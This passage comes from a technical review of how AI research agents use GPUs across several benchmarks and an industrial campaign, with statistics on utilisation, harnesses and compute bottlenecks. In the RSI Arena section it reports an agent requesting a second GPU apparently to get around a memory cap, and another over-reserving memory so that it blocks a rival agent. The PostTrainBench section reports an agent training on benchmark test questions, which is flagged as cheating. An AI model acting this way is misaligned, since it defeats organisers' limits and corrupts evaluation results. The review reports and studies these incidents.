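Several agents can also share one GPU. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three copies of Malena on one A100, again with the four time messages. After 12 hours on 14 competitions, the best submission by true test score had an average percentile rank of 70.4, compared with 63.2 for a single copy, which had evidently left some of the machine's capacity unused.

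Almost none of that gain carried over to the final score. When the harness chose the submission with the best agent-reported score, three copies scored 59.8 and one scored 58.8. This may be because each copy designs its own validation test, so the harness compares scores measured in different ways. AIRA2 avoids this by scoring every program on the same hidden answers.

Letting the copies message one another made results worse. In a 24-hour test on the same competitions, three communicating copies earned medals in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 55.7% for a single agent, a difference of 22.4 points (95% interval 10.8 to 33.7). Sharing programs helped AIRA2's workers, but allowing agents to talk was not enough to make them cooperate well.

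### A harness that plans first

The most successful remedy in ComputeWise was a harness that makes the agent plan before it runs anything. The agent lists every job it might need and guesses how long each will take. It marks some as checks, which are the jobs that could rule out a candidate with the least compute. A candidate's other jobs can't run until it has passed its checks.

A conventional program then runs the plan. It gives each free GPU the job with the longest chain of work depending on it, so a job long enough to determine the finishing time should start early. The program calls the agent when a result needs a decision. If the agent rejects a candidate, the program cancels that candidate's remaining jobs.

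Claude Sonnet 5.5 used this harness for the decision about cache methods. After thirty minutes, one method scored 59.96 against 62.42 for the uncompressed model, a gap just over the permitted 2 points. The agent rejected it seven seconds later, and the program then stopped one running evaluation and removed two from the queue, including the 8.1-hour one. The agent rejected six methods in this way within half an hour and finished in 4.5 hours. In an unaided run, the same model launched all forty evaluations and took 9.7 hours.

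To summarise the harness's benefit, Pakhomov and colleagues took the median ratio for each pairing of model and task and counted anything above 1 as excess, so a ratio of 1.44 has an excess of 0.44. Across five models and 39 pairings, the harness cut the total excess by 82%, from 31.3 to 5.6. The reduction was about 90% for the three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These percentages are reductions in the delay beyond the careful schedule, not in total GPU time.

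Written instructions alone gave some of the benefit. In an earlier version, agents followed a similar plan by hand and brought the ratio down to 1.02 in version A of the five-setup task, mostly by rejecting one setup early. On a table with forty jobs to fit into nine hours, the two Claude models tested had ratios of 1.27 and 1.13 by hand and 1.00 with the program.

The program still depends on a good plan. When the task was to compare three optimizers with 95% confidence, a careful schedule could stop after 24 of the 49 training runs. Only 27 of 48 plans included a check for whether the answer was already clear. Another 17 went through all 49 training runs and took just over twice as long as the careful schedule. Claude Haiku never included a check, while Claude Opus included one in 15 of 16 plans.

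On the eight-GPU table, every plan underestimated the length of the 8.1-hour job relative to the others, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. The program also made its own errors in predicting job lengths. When Pakhomov and colleagues recalculated the schedules with the correct length for that job, the program still started it immediately in only 21 of 47 cases.

### Limits of the simulated tests

The 52% figure probably understates how well agents use GPUs in ordinary research, because Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks that produced waste. They screened 28 realistic designs and dropped twelve because unaided agents wasted too little time on them, and two more because the sentence about busy GPUs solved most of the problem. The sentence and scheduler therefore failed on the final nine tasks partly because of how the tasks were selected.

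The harness was adjusted on the same nine tasks used to test it, so its benefit may be smaller on other tasks. Most of the unaided medians for the Claude models come from only two or three runs. The instructions for both versions of the five-setup task call for each setup's average result, so an agent could reasonably think it has to do runs that ComputeWise counts as unneeded.

All the agents worked on simulated GPUs. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated 194 of the recorded jobs on physical H200s without an agent and found that all 14 decisions based on training time stayed the same. But the decision about cache methods changed under a newer version of PyTorch. The simulator slows jobs too much when two share a GPU. Correcting for this on one table lowered Claude Opus 5.5's median ratio from 1.41 to 1.23 and GPT-6 Astra's from 1.29 to 1.14.

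The tests don't measure how much the wasted time would lower a score, since the answer is the same however long the agent takes. As a rough illustration, if a careful agent has time for 48 independent tries and submits the best, an agent that takes 1.44 times as long per try has time for only 33. Under the earlier approximation for the expected best result, the slower agent loses about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly half the gain from doubling its GPUs. But an open-ended search has no rule for identifying unnecessary experiments, and nobody has tested the planning harness on experiments that an agent invents as it goes.

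### Different harnesses on one A100

On real MLE-bench tasks, changing the harness can change the score a great deal on the same hardware. Brilliantov and colleagues ran five agents on 30 competitions, each with GLM 5.2, one A100 and 24 hours. Malena earned medals in 62.5% of attempts, while the four published harnesses did so in 24.4% to 47.1%. Malena led the best of them by about 15 points, which is similar to AIRA2's gain from using four GPUs instead of one on almost the same set of competitions.

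Malena is the team's own agent, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the others, although they did fix faults in the other harnesses. Malena's lead also depended on the language model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a harness called Arbor had a higher medal rate, 50.0% against Malena's 44.4%, though the difference could be chance.

A cleaner comparison changes only how the agent divides its 24 hours. Malena works in one continuous session, and the harness prompts it to continue whenever it stops early. The alternative was separate attempts of up to six hours each that shared no information. On 29 competitions, the continuous session had a medal rate 11.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 5.6 to 18.6). It could reuse trained models and data-processing code, while each separate attempt had to start again.

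Separate attempts can also leave time unused. Brilliantov and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for a single solution, but agents finished much sooner on average. But extra time doesn't always help an agent that has run out of good ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each ResearchGym task another 12 hours on the same GPU, and the results didn't improve.

### Written skills for research agents

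In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much larger machine, with eight H200 GPUs, for 12 hours. Their benchmark, Agent4Sci, covers 20 scientific problems, such as forecasting forest carbon and predicting molecular properties. Agents start from a strong published model and try to improve it without seeing the test data.

The agents often left GPUs idle or ran experiments one after another when they could have run them together. Claude Opus 4.6 checked results and planned new experiments for the full 12 hours, while Codex, with GPT-5.4, was active for about one hour on average. Codex wrote a script that tried more than a hundred experiments, then waited for it to finish without analysing any results along the way.

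Zhong and colleagues then wrote three sets of instructions, called skills, based on the problems they had seen. The first tells the agent to read the scientific literature and plan ambitious experiments. The second explains how to manage experiments, such as by testing code briefly before a full run, preventing jobs from competing for processor cores, and running several small jobs on one GPU. The third tells the agent to review its progress every hour.

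Together, the skills raised the average improvement over the published models from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. Claude Opus improved on 18 of the 20 problems and Codex on 12. A few large gains raised the averages considerably. Five problems account for about two thirds of Claude Opus's total gain, and its median gain was 4.8 percentage points, half the average. Codex did much worse with the skills on some problems, including one about electrical power grids, where it went from a 4.6% improvement to a 12.8% loss.

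Zhong and colleagues didn't test the skills separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better use of the GPUs. Some of it clearly came from better ideas. On the carbon task, Claude Opus without the skills produced a combination of 14 models that took about 49 GPU-hours to train. With the skills, it found a different design that took less than 6 GPU-hours and raised the improvement from 14.7% to 35.3%.

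Another test with the same machine and time limit also suggests that ideas matter more than keeping the GPUs busy. Zhong and colleagues restricted Claude Opus to hyperparameter search, in which the agent adjusts settings such as the learning rate but can't change the model's design. This kind of search is easy to spread across eight GPUs. On six problems, it improved on the published results by an average of 2.8%, compared with 19.9% when Claude Opus could change anything.

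The gains from the skills may be smaller on other benchmarks, because Zhong and colleagues wrote the skills after studying failures on these same problems. Chance also affects the results. In four runs without skills on the power-grid problem, Claude Opus's improvement ranged from 29.4% to 65.3%.

The experiment-management skill includes the instruction that "All GPUs must be working at all times", much like the sentence that failed in ComputeWise. But it also gives priority to ambitious experiments and forbids the agent to spend the first round retuning the published model. This guidance on what to run may be why the instruction did no obvious harm here. The plan in ComputeWise served a similar purpose, and agents there did best when they had to decide what each job was for before filling the GPUs.

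## Records of how agents use their GPUs

In most evaluations nobody varies the hardware or tells agents how to use it, so the evidence about GPUs comes from logs of which jobs ran, how long they occupied a GPU and how they ended. These logs cover some very large runs, but the agents chose how much computation to use, so any link between GPU use and scores is hard to interpret.

### Holding, computing and waiting

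A job can hold a GPU without computing on it, so *Athanor* measures the time GPUs are held separately from the time they spend computing. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with a machine of eight 80 GB GPUs, spent 104 hours turning a 4-billion-parameter base model into a general assistant. Jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 available GPU-hours, or 93%.

| What held the GPUs | Share of available GPU-hours |
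|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 40% |
| Other training | 14% |
| Generating answers to train on | 17% |
| Evaluating models | 22% |
| Nothing | 7% |

According to their own readings, the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the available time. GPUs were held but not computing for about 600 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning accounts for 155 of these, because each step waits for the longest answer in its batch, and GPUs that finish early are almost idle until then. Jobs and evaluations took about another 90 GPU-hours to start up.

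Even the 75% figure probably overstates how much of the GPUs' computing capacity was in use. A standard utilisation reading counts any moment when a program is running on the GPU, whether it uses all of the chip's arithmetic units or only a few.

GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of the available hours. A typical agent turn took 4 seconds, while a typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours. The harness also ran jobs in the background and sent each result to the agent immediately. A faster language model would therefore have freed almost no GPU time in this campaign. However, GPUs had no job for 7% of the time, and waiting for agents explains only a small part of that. The figure of less than 1% may leave out GPUs that an agent left without a job while it waited for a different job to finish.

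None of these measurements separates needed from unneeded work, as ComputeWise could because its tasks had known answers.

On a shared cluster, the number of GPUs an agent holds can also be misleading. In *RSI Arena*, the memory reservations that led to the cap of 64 GB per GPU did not count against agents' budgets. MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran four single-GPU jobs on one machine and reserved 120 GB of memory for each, which left the machine's other four GPUs idle and blocked another agent's job. A minute after the cap took effect, Grok 4.7 began requesting two GPUs instead of one for its evaluation jobs and raised their memory from 80 GB to 120 GB, apparently using the second GPU to get a larger memory allowance.

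### Ten agents with 1,000 GPU-hours each

*RSI Arena* lets readers compare GPU use with results across ten agents. In the first stage, each agent trained the same base model, and people then compared the finished models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The organisers turned these votes into ratings adjusted for answer length and formatting. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them. The organisers also calculated benchmark progress, meaning how far a model moved from the base model's score (0%) to that of NVIDIA's own assistant (100%) on the median of 12 tests.

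The last two columns cover the second stage, when agents improved their models using the votes. The change in rating is relative to NVIDIA's assistant, which took part both times.

| Agent | GPU-hours, first stage | Benchmark progress | Human rating | GPU-hours, second stage | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 | 132 | +6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 | 120 | +10 |
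| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 | 227 | −14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 | 144 | +9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 | 522 | +68 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 | 293 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 | 10 | +45 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 | 482 | +60 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 | 434 | +98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 | 516 | +172 |

In the first stage, GPU-hours and human ratings had a rank correlation of −0.21. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the agents in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. GPU-hours and benchmark progress had a correlation of −0.01. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its model above those of Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

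Ten agents are too few to learn much from this correlation. The organisers note that a value between about −0.65 and +0.65 could be chance, and by a standard approximation the 95% interval for the −0.21 is roughly −0.75 to +0.5. Removing just the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent changes the correlation to +0.05. People rated that agent's model last, and its answers were very short, with a median of 61 tokens.

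Gemini's win over the two heavy GPU users is also weaker than its rating suggests. Its 43-point lead over Muse Spark could be due to chance, given the uncertainty in both ratings. On the benchmarks, Gemini's model made the same progress as DeepSeek's and slightly less than Muse Spark's.

### Self-chosen spending

A larger problem is that the agents differ in skill and each chose how much GPU time to use. Suppose every 100 GPU-hours adds 5 points to any agent's rating. A skilled agent that would get 1,000 points with no GPU time uses 200 GPU-hours and ends at 1,010. A weaker agent that would get 900 uses 1,000 GPU-hours because it keeps trying, and ends at 950. Comparing the two would suggest that the extra 800 GPU-hours lowered the rating by 60 points, when they raised it by 40.

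Suppose an agent's score is aS + bG, where S is skill and G is GPU-hours. A straight line fitted to the scores of many agents against their GPU-hours has a slope of b + a·cov(S, G)/var(G). The first term is the real effect of GPU time. The second is a bias, which is negative if more skilled agents tend to use less GPU time and positive if they tend to use more. With one run per agent and no separate measure of skill, nobody can tell the two terms apart.

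According to the logs, the agents' GPU use often had little to do with how much more GPU time could have helped. Gemini stopped after 12 hours because its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test Gemini had put together. That test could show almost no further improvement, even though the model had closed only 41% of the gap on the organisers' benchmarks. Grok 4.7 ran out of credit for its own model calls at hour 102, with 698 GPU-hours unused. MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview joined about two days late, so they had less time to use the same budget.

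The totals also include GPU time that couldn't have affected the result. GPT-6 Astra nominated its final model at hour 43 and kept it for the remaining four days. It spent about half its GPU time on another kind of training and never submitted a model from it. According to Astra's description of its final model, the jobs that produced it took only 8.7 of the 761 GPU-hours. Some of the rest was useful, since Astra had to try alternatives to find out which was best.

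The amount of training done per GPU-hour also varied. GLM-5.3 spent its first seven hours and 39 test jobs trying to use a standard training program that ran out of memory. It then wrote its own program, which ran about seven times faster.

The second stage gives the opposite result, with a rank correlation of about +0.54 between GPU-hours and change in rating. Comparing each agent with its own earlier result removes some of the effect of skill. But this correlation could also be chance, and the models with the lowest first-stage ratings had the most room to improve. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most after its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Some of that gain probably came from noticing that people disliked very short answers, which takes little GPU time.

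### More training on the same machine

How much training an agent completes can be more informative than how long it has the GPUs. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven agents the same hardware and time to prepare a base model for reinforcement learning. Five agents trained on 0.23 to 2.0 billion tokens, while the other six trained on 5.9 to 13.2 billion. Those five had the lowest scores, and four of them did worse than an unprepared base model.

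More computation may explain this, but the agents that trained on more data may also have been better at choosing it. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.319 against 0.201 for the runner-up, and took 97% of its tokens from examples of step-by-step reasoning.

When agents trained a language model from scratch, the three best got better results than the human-written recipe with less computation on the same hardware. The human recipe trained a model with 1.48 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens. The three agents' models had 1.15 to 1.44 billion parameters and trained on 16.6 to 21.6 billion tokens, yet all three predicted unseen text better. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of the arithmetic involved, and by this measure each agent used at most two thirds as much as the human recipe.

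Whether an idle GPU indicates waste also depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues had agents write a harness for coding agents and supplied the language models for testing it. An agent on this task would probably have needed its own GPU mainly to try out GPU programs, so low utilisation would be weak evidence of waste.

### GPU use in scientific prediction

Agents have even more choice when a task doesn't require a GPU. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as which of 13 additives gives the highest yield in a chemical reaction. The agent ranks the options, and its score is the rank correlation between its ranking and the measured order, so random guessing averages 0. Each agent had one H20 GPU and eight hours, and could search the web, run simulations or just reason about the chemistry.

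Agents checked for a GPU in 98% of the 1,155 scored runs on published experiments, but successfully computed on it in only 22%. The share of runs with successful GPU computation ranged from 7% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro to 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These two models had almost the same average score, 0.296 and 0.308 respectively, after adjustment for the tasks each completed.

Agents had to install the GPU software themselves, and 36% of the 258 runs that started a GPU workload hit an error, most often because a software library failed to load. But 255 runs completed at least one workload, so the errors seem to have delayed agents more often than they kept them from using the GPU.

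Runs that used the GPU lasted a median of 4.9 hours, compared with 1.0 hours for the rest. They also scored 0.035 higher (95% interval −0.019 to 0.090). Tu and colleagues adjusted this comparison for the model and the task, so it is better evidence than the raw correlation in *RSI Arena*. The difference was larger, at 0.051 (interval 0.011 to 0.092), in the 185 runs whose output includes the GPU's name. Using the GPU may have a small benefit, but this is one of several comparisons they made.

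The adjustment can't remove every effect of letting models choose when to use the GPU. The GPU would look more useful than it is if models tended to use it when they had a good simulation for the problem, and less useful if they tended to use it when they had no better approach.

One task suggests that the choice of what to calculate often matters more. All thirteen combinations of model and settings spent 4.7 to 8.0 hours on quantum chemistry to rank eight light-emitting molecules by efficiency. Five ranked the molecules by the processes that drain energy from the light-emitting state and scored between 0.55 and 0.88, while four relied mainly on how strongly each molecule emits and scored between −0.50 and 0.17.

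Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at both medium and maximum reasoning effort. Runs at maximum effort lasted a median of 4.8 times as long, but their average score was 0.022 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test didn't change the GPU, but it suggests that Astra's scores weren't limited by its time for reasoning and simulation.

### What logs can diagnose

Logs are most useful for finding practical problems. In *Athanor*, only 26 of 500 jobs failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. Agents in *RSI Arena* ran 5,391 jobs in the first stage, of which 73% completed and 6% failed. The agents cancelled another 8%, and the scheduler stopped 12% to take back GPUs it had lent. One of Kimi K3's eight-GPU jobs waited almost 31 hours in the queue, and the next five ran out of memory. More GPUs would have shortened the queue, but fixing the crashes would have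 required better code or more memory.

A job's recorded status isn't always reliable. Step 5 Preview found that two of its supposedly new models were unchanged copies because training had crashed, although the cluster had recorded the jobs as completed. A low failure rate also doesn't mean an agent used its allowance well. All 50 of Gemini's jobs succeeded, but it left 98% of its GPU-hours unused.

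Logs also show which budget ran out first. Grok had too little credit for model calls, so a larger GPU allowance alone would not have helped it. Muse Spark used all of its GPU-hours, but this does not show that it needed more, because it had nominated its final model at hour 56 and found nothing it preferred in the remaining 88 hours. Time was rarely the problem in the prediction tasks, since only nine of 1,300 runs reached the eight-hour limit with a ranking already written.

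A log can give a rough idea of how an agent would have done with a smaller budget. The best score in *Athanor* reached about 50 after the team had spent $1,100, mostly on GPU time, and about 60 after $2,400. The final model, which averaged 66.1, came after about $10,300. Stopping at $2,400 would have left the team with a model that scored about 60, or perhaps a better one if the agents had known about the limit and planned for it. The log can't show what another $10,000 would have bought, because the agents might have found a new method or run out of ideas. Someone would have to run the same agents again with more hardware to find out.

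## Human and reference results as a test of what the hardware allows

Rerunning an evaluation on a bigger machine can show what limits a score, but it is expensive. Someone else's result on the same task can also help, if it's clear what hardware produced it.

Let C(h) be the best score anyone could reach with hardware h within the task's time limit and rules. Suppose an agent scores 60 and a person working under the same conditions scores 75. Then C(h) is at least 75, and the agent is at least 15 points below it. The agent's score is limited by its skill, though hardware may also limit it.

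A result from a smaller machine than the agent's also shows that the score is possible on the agent's hardware, because anyone with the bigger machine could leave part of it idle and get the same score. A result from a bigger machine doesn't show this. If a person used eight GPUs to score 75 and an agent with one GPU scored 60, the best possible score on one GPU could be 90, 75 or just the 60 the agent got.

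This test can only set a lower bound on C(h). An agent that beats every known result raises that bound to its own score, but C(h) could still be much higher. The reference score also has to be genuine and repeatable, because a lucky result on a short test, or one from a model trained on the test answers, doesn't show what the hardware allows.

The reference can be another agent. Malena outperformed four other harnesses with the same language model and the same A100, which showed that those four were well below what that model and GPU allowed.

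### Experts on the same machines

RE-Bench is best suited to this test because human experts worked on its tasks with the same machines as the agents. Rank and colleagues describe it as a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks with human baselines. If an expert beats an agent in the same number of hours, the agent's score on that task is limited by its skill rather than by the hardware.

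An agent's win over a human expert is harder to interpret, because agents write code much faster than people do. Under a short time limit, the expert may finish few experiments and leave the GPUs idle, so the agent could win and still score far below what the hardware allows. With more hours, the expert's slow start matters less, and the expert could win on the same machine. RE-Bench's time limits vary, so a comparison with its experts means little unless the limit is stated.

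### Kaggle competitors

MLE-bench compares agents with people whose hardware is unknown, because Kaggle leaderboards don't record it. The difference in time probably matters more. A competitor who kept a single GPU busy for eight weeks would use 1,344 GPU-hours, or 56 times the agent's 24.

The competitors also had more information. Kaggle often lets teams submit up to five times a day and see a score for each submission on the public leaderboard, while an agent on MLE-bench can check only whether its file is valid. Agents, however, have newer tools, which Chan and colleagues give as one reason for caution about o1-preview's result. It averaged seven gold medals per pass, and a person needs only five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster.

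The fact that people reached bronze under these conditions doesn't show that one A10 can reach it in 24 hours. Running the competitors' own code on the agents' machine could show that it can. Chan and colleagues already compare each agent's program with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition to catch copying. If one of those notebooks reached bronze on the A10 within 24 hours, any agent that fell short in that competition would be limited by skill rather than hardware.

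The agents' medals give a lower bound on how many competitions allow a medal on the hardware provided. o1-preview had 16 attempts at each competition, and its pass@8, averaged over the competitions, was 34.1%. A competition counts as zero in that average if the agent never won a medal there, and as at most one otherwise. Since 34.1% of 75 is 25.6, o1-preview must have won a medal at least once in 26 or more of the 75 competitions. In all of these, at least a bronze medal was achievable with one A10 in 24 hours.

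In a typical pass, o1-preview earned only about 13 medals, so it missed bronze in at least 13 competitions where it succeeded on another attempt with the same machine. Some of those successes may have been lucky, but hardware alone can't explain the misses. These results don't show whether hardware was the limit in the other competitions. Recent agents have much higher medal rates, but they mostly had faster GPUs, so their results don't show this either.

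### Official models and PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten GPU-hours and compares its results with the official instruction-tuned versions of the benchmark's base models, which took far more computation to make. In March 2026, Rank and colleagues reported an average of 51.1% for the official models and 23.2 ± 1.8% for the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The 28-point gap reflects differences in both skill and hardware.

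The 51.1% isn't an upper limit for agents either. An official model has to chat, write code and reason about many subjects, while an agent can train a separate model for each test. C(h) for ten hours on an H100 could be above or below 51.1%.

The overall score is an average of seven tests, with each test weighted in proportion to 1/(official score − untrained score). With these weights, the fraction (agent − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5) is the plain average, over the seven tests, of how far the agent got from the untrained model's score to the official one. The table also includes newer results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), whose agent had the same ten hours on one H100.

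| Model or agent | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base models | 7.5% | 0% |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.2 | 31.7% | 55% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 72% |
| Official models | 51.1% | 100% |

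The second row shows that about a quarter of the gap has little to do with training. Untrained models often answer correctly but in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt help with that. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

The newer results also help explain the March gap of 27.9 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and the official models. TrainExplorer's 39.0% shows that C(h) is at least that high, so at least 15.8 of those points were due to skill. Each test is a separate task, so combining the best published result on each gives a slightly higher lower bound of 40.3%. The roughly 11 points above that bound could be due to skill, hardware or both. Agents can search the web, so newly published training data may also have helped the later ones a little.

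TrainExplorer and Claude Code used the same language model, GLM-5.2, so the 7.3-point difference between them comes from the harness. TrainExplorer first searches a library of more than 300 papers for training methods that suit the task. It then changes one part of the data processing or training at a time, to isolate the effect of each change. It switched to a different data source or kind of training between consecutive runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6.

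TrainExplorer's score may be slightly too high as a bound. TrainExplorer submits whichever model scored highest in evaluation during the search. If the search used the same questions as the final test, some of the winning scores were partly due to luck. Luck affects scores most on AIME 2025, a mathematics test with only 30 questions.

### Function calling

Ten hours on one H100 are clearly enough to beat one of the targets, the score of Google's official version of Gemma-3-4B on BFCL. In this test of function calling, a model reads a request and a description of a software function, and has to write the correct call. Google's version scored 67%, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% within the ten hours. The agent had the easier job, since it trained for this test alone and Google was building a general-purpose model.

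The 89% is open to doubt because part of BFCL's public data is labelled as training data but contains the test questions. Rank and colleagues found GPT-5.1 Codex Max cheating on BFCL with three of the four base models, often because it didn't recognise that the data contained test questions. A language model checks every run for cheating, and a flagged run receives the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably came from a run that passed, though the checker can make mistakes.

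Later results are more convincing because several agents beat the official models' average of 85.0% across all four base models. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4%, and TrainExplorer averaged 92.0%. Hardware alone therefore doesn't explain why an agent scores far below this on BFCL. The agent may not lack skill either, since flagged runs also lower the average. Cursor with Grok 4.5 averaged 1.5%, the same as the untrained models, which could mean failed training, cheating or both.

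Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, also beat an official model on BFCL, by 64.5% to 63.0%, and recorded no cheating. This result adds almost no evidence, because the untrained model already scored 64.0% in their tests. Their average across the seven PostTrainBench tests is more informative. Starting from the base model Qwen3-4B, their agent averaged 54.5%, compared with 28.1% for the untrained model and 66.5% for the official one. This average is unweighted and covers only one base model, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table.

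### Unused time

GPT-5.3 Codex stopped well before the ten-hour limit on PostTrainBench. At medium reasoning effort, it stopped after an average of 53 minutes and scored 13.8%. At high effort, it stopped after 99 minutes and scored 17.8%. A longer time limit alone would therefore not have raised either score, though a faster GPU might have.

Rank and colleagues abandoned a trial of a 20-hour limit because agents often stopped before ten hours. Agents scored about 10 to 12% after one hour and improved with more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours, so it is the only one of the two that seems likely to have gained from a slightly longer limit.

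### Experiments on 64 GPUs each

Companies use far more hardware than any of these benchmarks provide. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that improve the model used to rank search suggestions on a large platform. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looks for ideas, chooses about seven changes and writes the code for each. The harness then trains all the changed models at once, along with a repeat run to measure how much the score varies by chance. Each training job uses 64 GPUs.

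A typical job took 3.5 hours from submission to result and used up to 227 GPU-hours, more than nine times what MLE-bench allows for an entire competition. Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 candidates and used about 360,000 GPU-hours, enough for 200 passes over MLE-bench. They kept 325 of the changes. In a live test, the final model raised search volume by 0.23 ± 0.15% but made results slower to appear.

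The ceiling test can't be applied here because no team of engineers ran the same campaign with the same GPUs. Progress slowed after the early gains, but the agent might have run out of good ideas, or the ranking model might have had little room left to improve.

### Whether small tasks overstate or understate agents

Small tasks may make agents look better than they would be at a company, because each experiment uses little compute and feedback is quick. In Karpathy's research loop, one GPU produces up to twelve results an hour, so an agent can try almost anything. At Meta, a round of seven candidates and a repeat run uses 512 GPUs for several hours, so a poor choice of experiments wastes much more compute.

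Benchmarks also give agents a clear goal. Chan and colleagues point out that MLE-bench provides well-defined problems, clean data and a fixed metric, while real researchers often have to find the right data and metric themselves. The first version of Meta's agents improved a measure of click prediction that gave too much credit for easy cases, and the gains didn't reliably carry over to users. The engineers had to design a better objective before the second version succeeded.

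Large experiments also make it harder to tell progress from luck, because repeating them takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues accepted a change only if it beat the repeat run by more than the average difference between past repeat runs. If those differences follow a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The acceptance rate was 29.6%, so many of the 325 accepted changes may have done nothing. The team treats them only as decisions made during the search and relies on the live test for evidence of improvement. A small benchmark can avoid much of this problem because repeating its experiments takes little compute.

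The opposite argument is that small tasks understate what agents can do because they rule out methods that need a lot of compute. On PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, and Claude Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of tasks. An agent that could run reinforcement learning well on a cluster has little chance to demonstrate that skill in ten hours on one GPU.

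But the hardware doesn't fully explain this choice. With the same GPU and time limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in 33% of tasks, so habit probably matters as well. The Meta campaign is better evidence for the argument, because several of the accepted changes were designs the engineers had never tried. A single-GPU benchmark couldn't show whether an agent can find improvements to a model of that size.

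Both arguments can be true of the same agent. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 58% of the gap on PostTrainBench and also wrote the changes at Meta, though at Meta it ran in a different harness and engineers guided the search. Results from one model aren't enough to predict performance at one scale from performance at the other.

### Compute as a bottleneck for automated research

Economists have studied a related question about whole companies. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a company would have far more research labour but no more GPUs for experiments, so progress would depend on how well labour can substitute for computation.

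Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research input, K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose a company starts with equal amounts of both inputs, weighted equally, and then gets ten times the labour. If σ is 2.58, research input rises 4.6-fold. If σ is close to 0, research input barely rises, because testing each idea still takes computing power, which hasn't increased.

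One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. As GPU time became cheaper relative to wages, the firms used more computing power per employee, a shift that should be large if the two are easy to substitute. The estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that labour can replace a good deal of computing power.

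A second version of the model gave the opposite result. In this version, research depends on the number of experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more computing power, so a firm can run fewer with the same amount. The estimated σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would make experiments a strict bottleneck.

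Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from only 27 yearly observations of four firms, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

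The disagreement between the two versions also applies to benchmarks with small hardware allowances. If small experiments predict what works in large models, an agent that does well on one GPU could make many useful discoveries without a cluster. If they don't, its ideas still have to be tested in large experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how much a firm saves by learning from smaller experiments, but a fixed saving doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, the predictions would have to keep getting better as frontier models grow.

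In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. They accept that small-scale experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but argue that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. They also cite estimates that research would speed up after full automation, with the pace of progress rising tenfold in about 18 months. Those estimates assume that no other bottleneck appears, so they can't rule out a shortage of GPUs as one.

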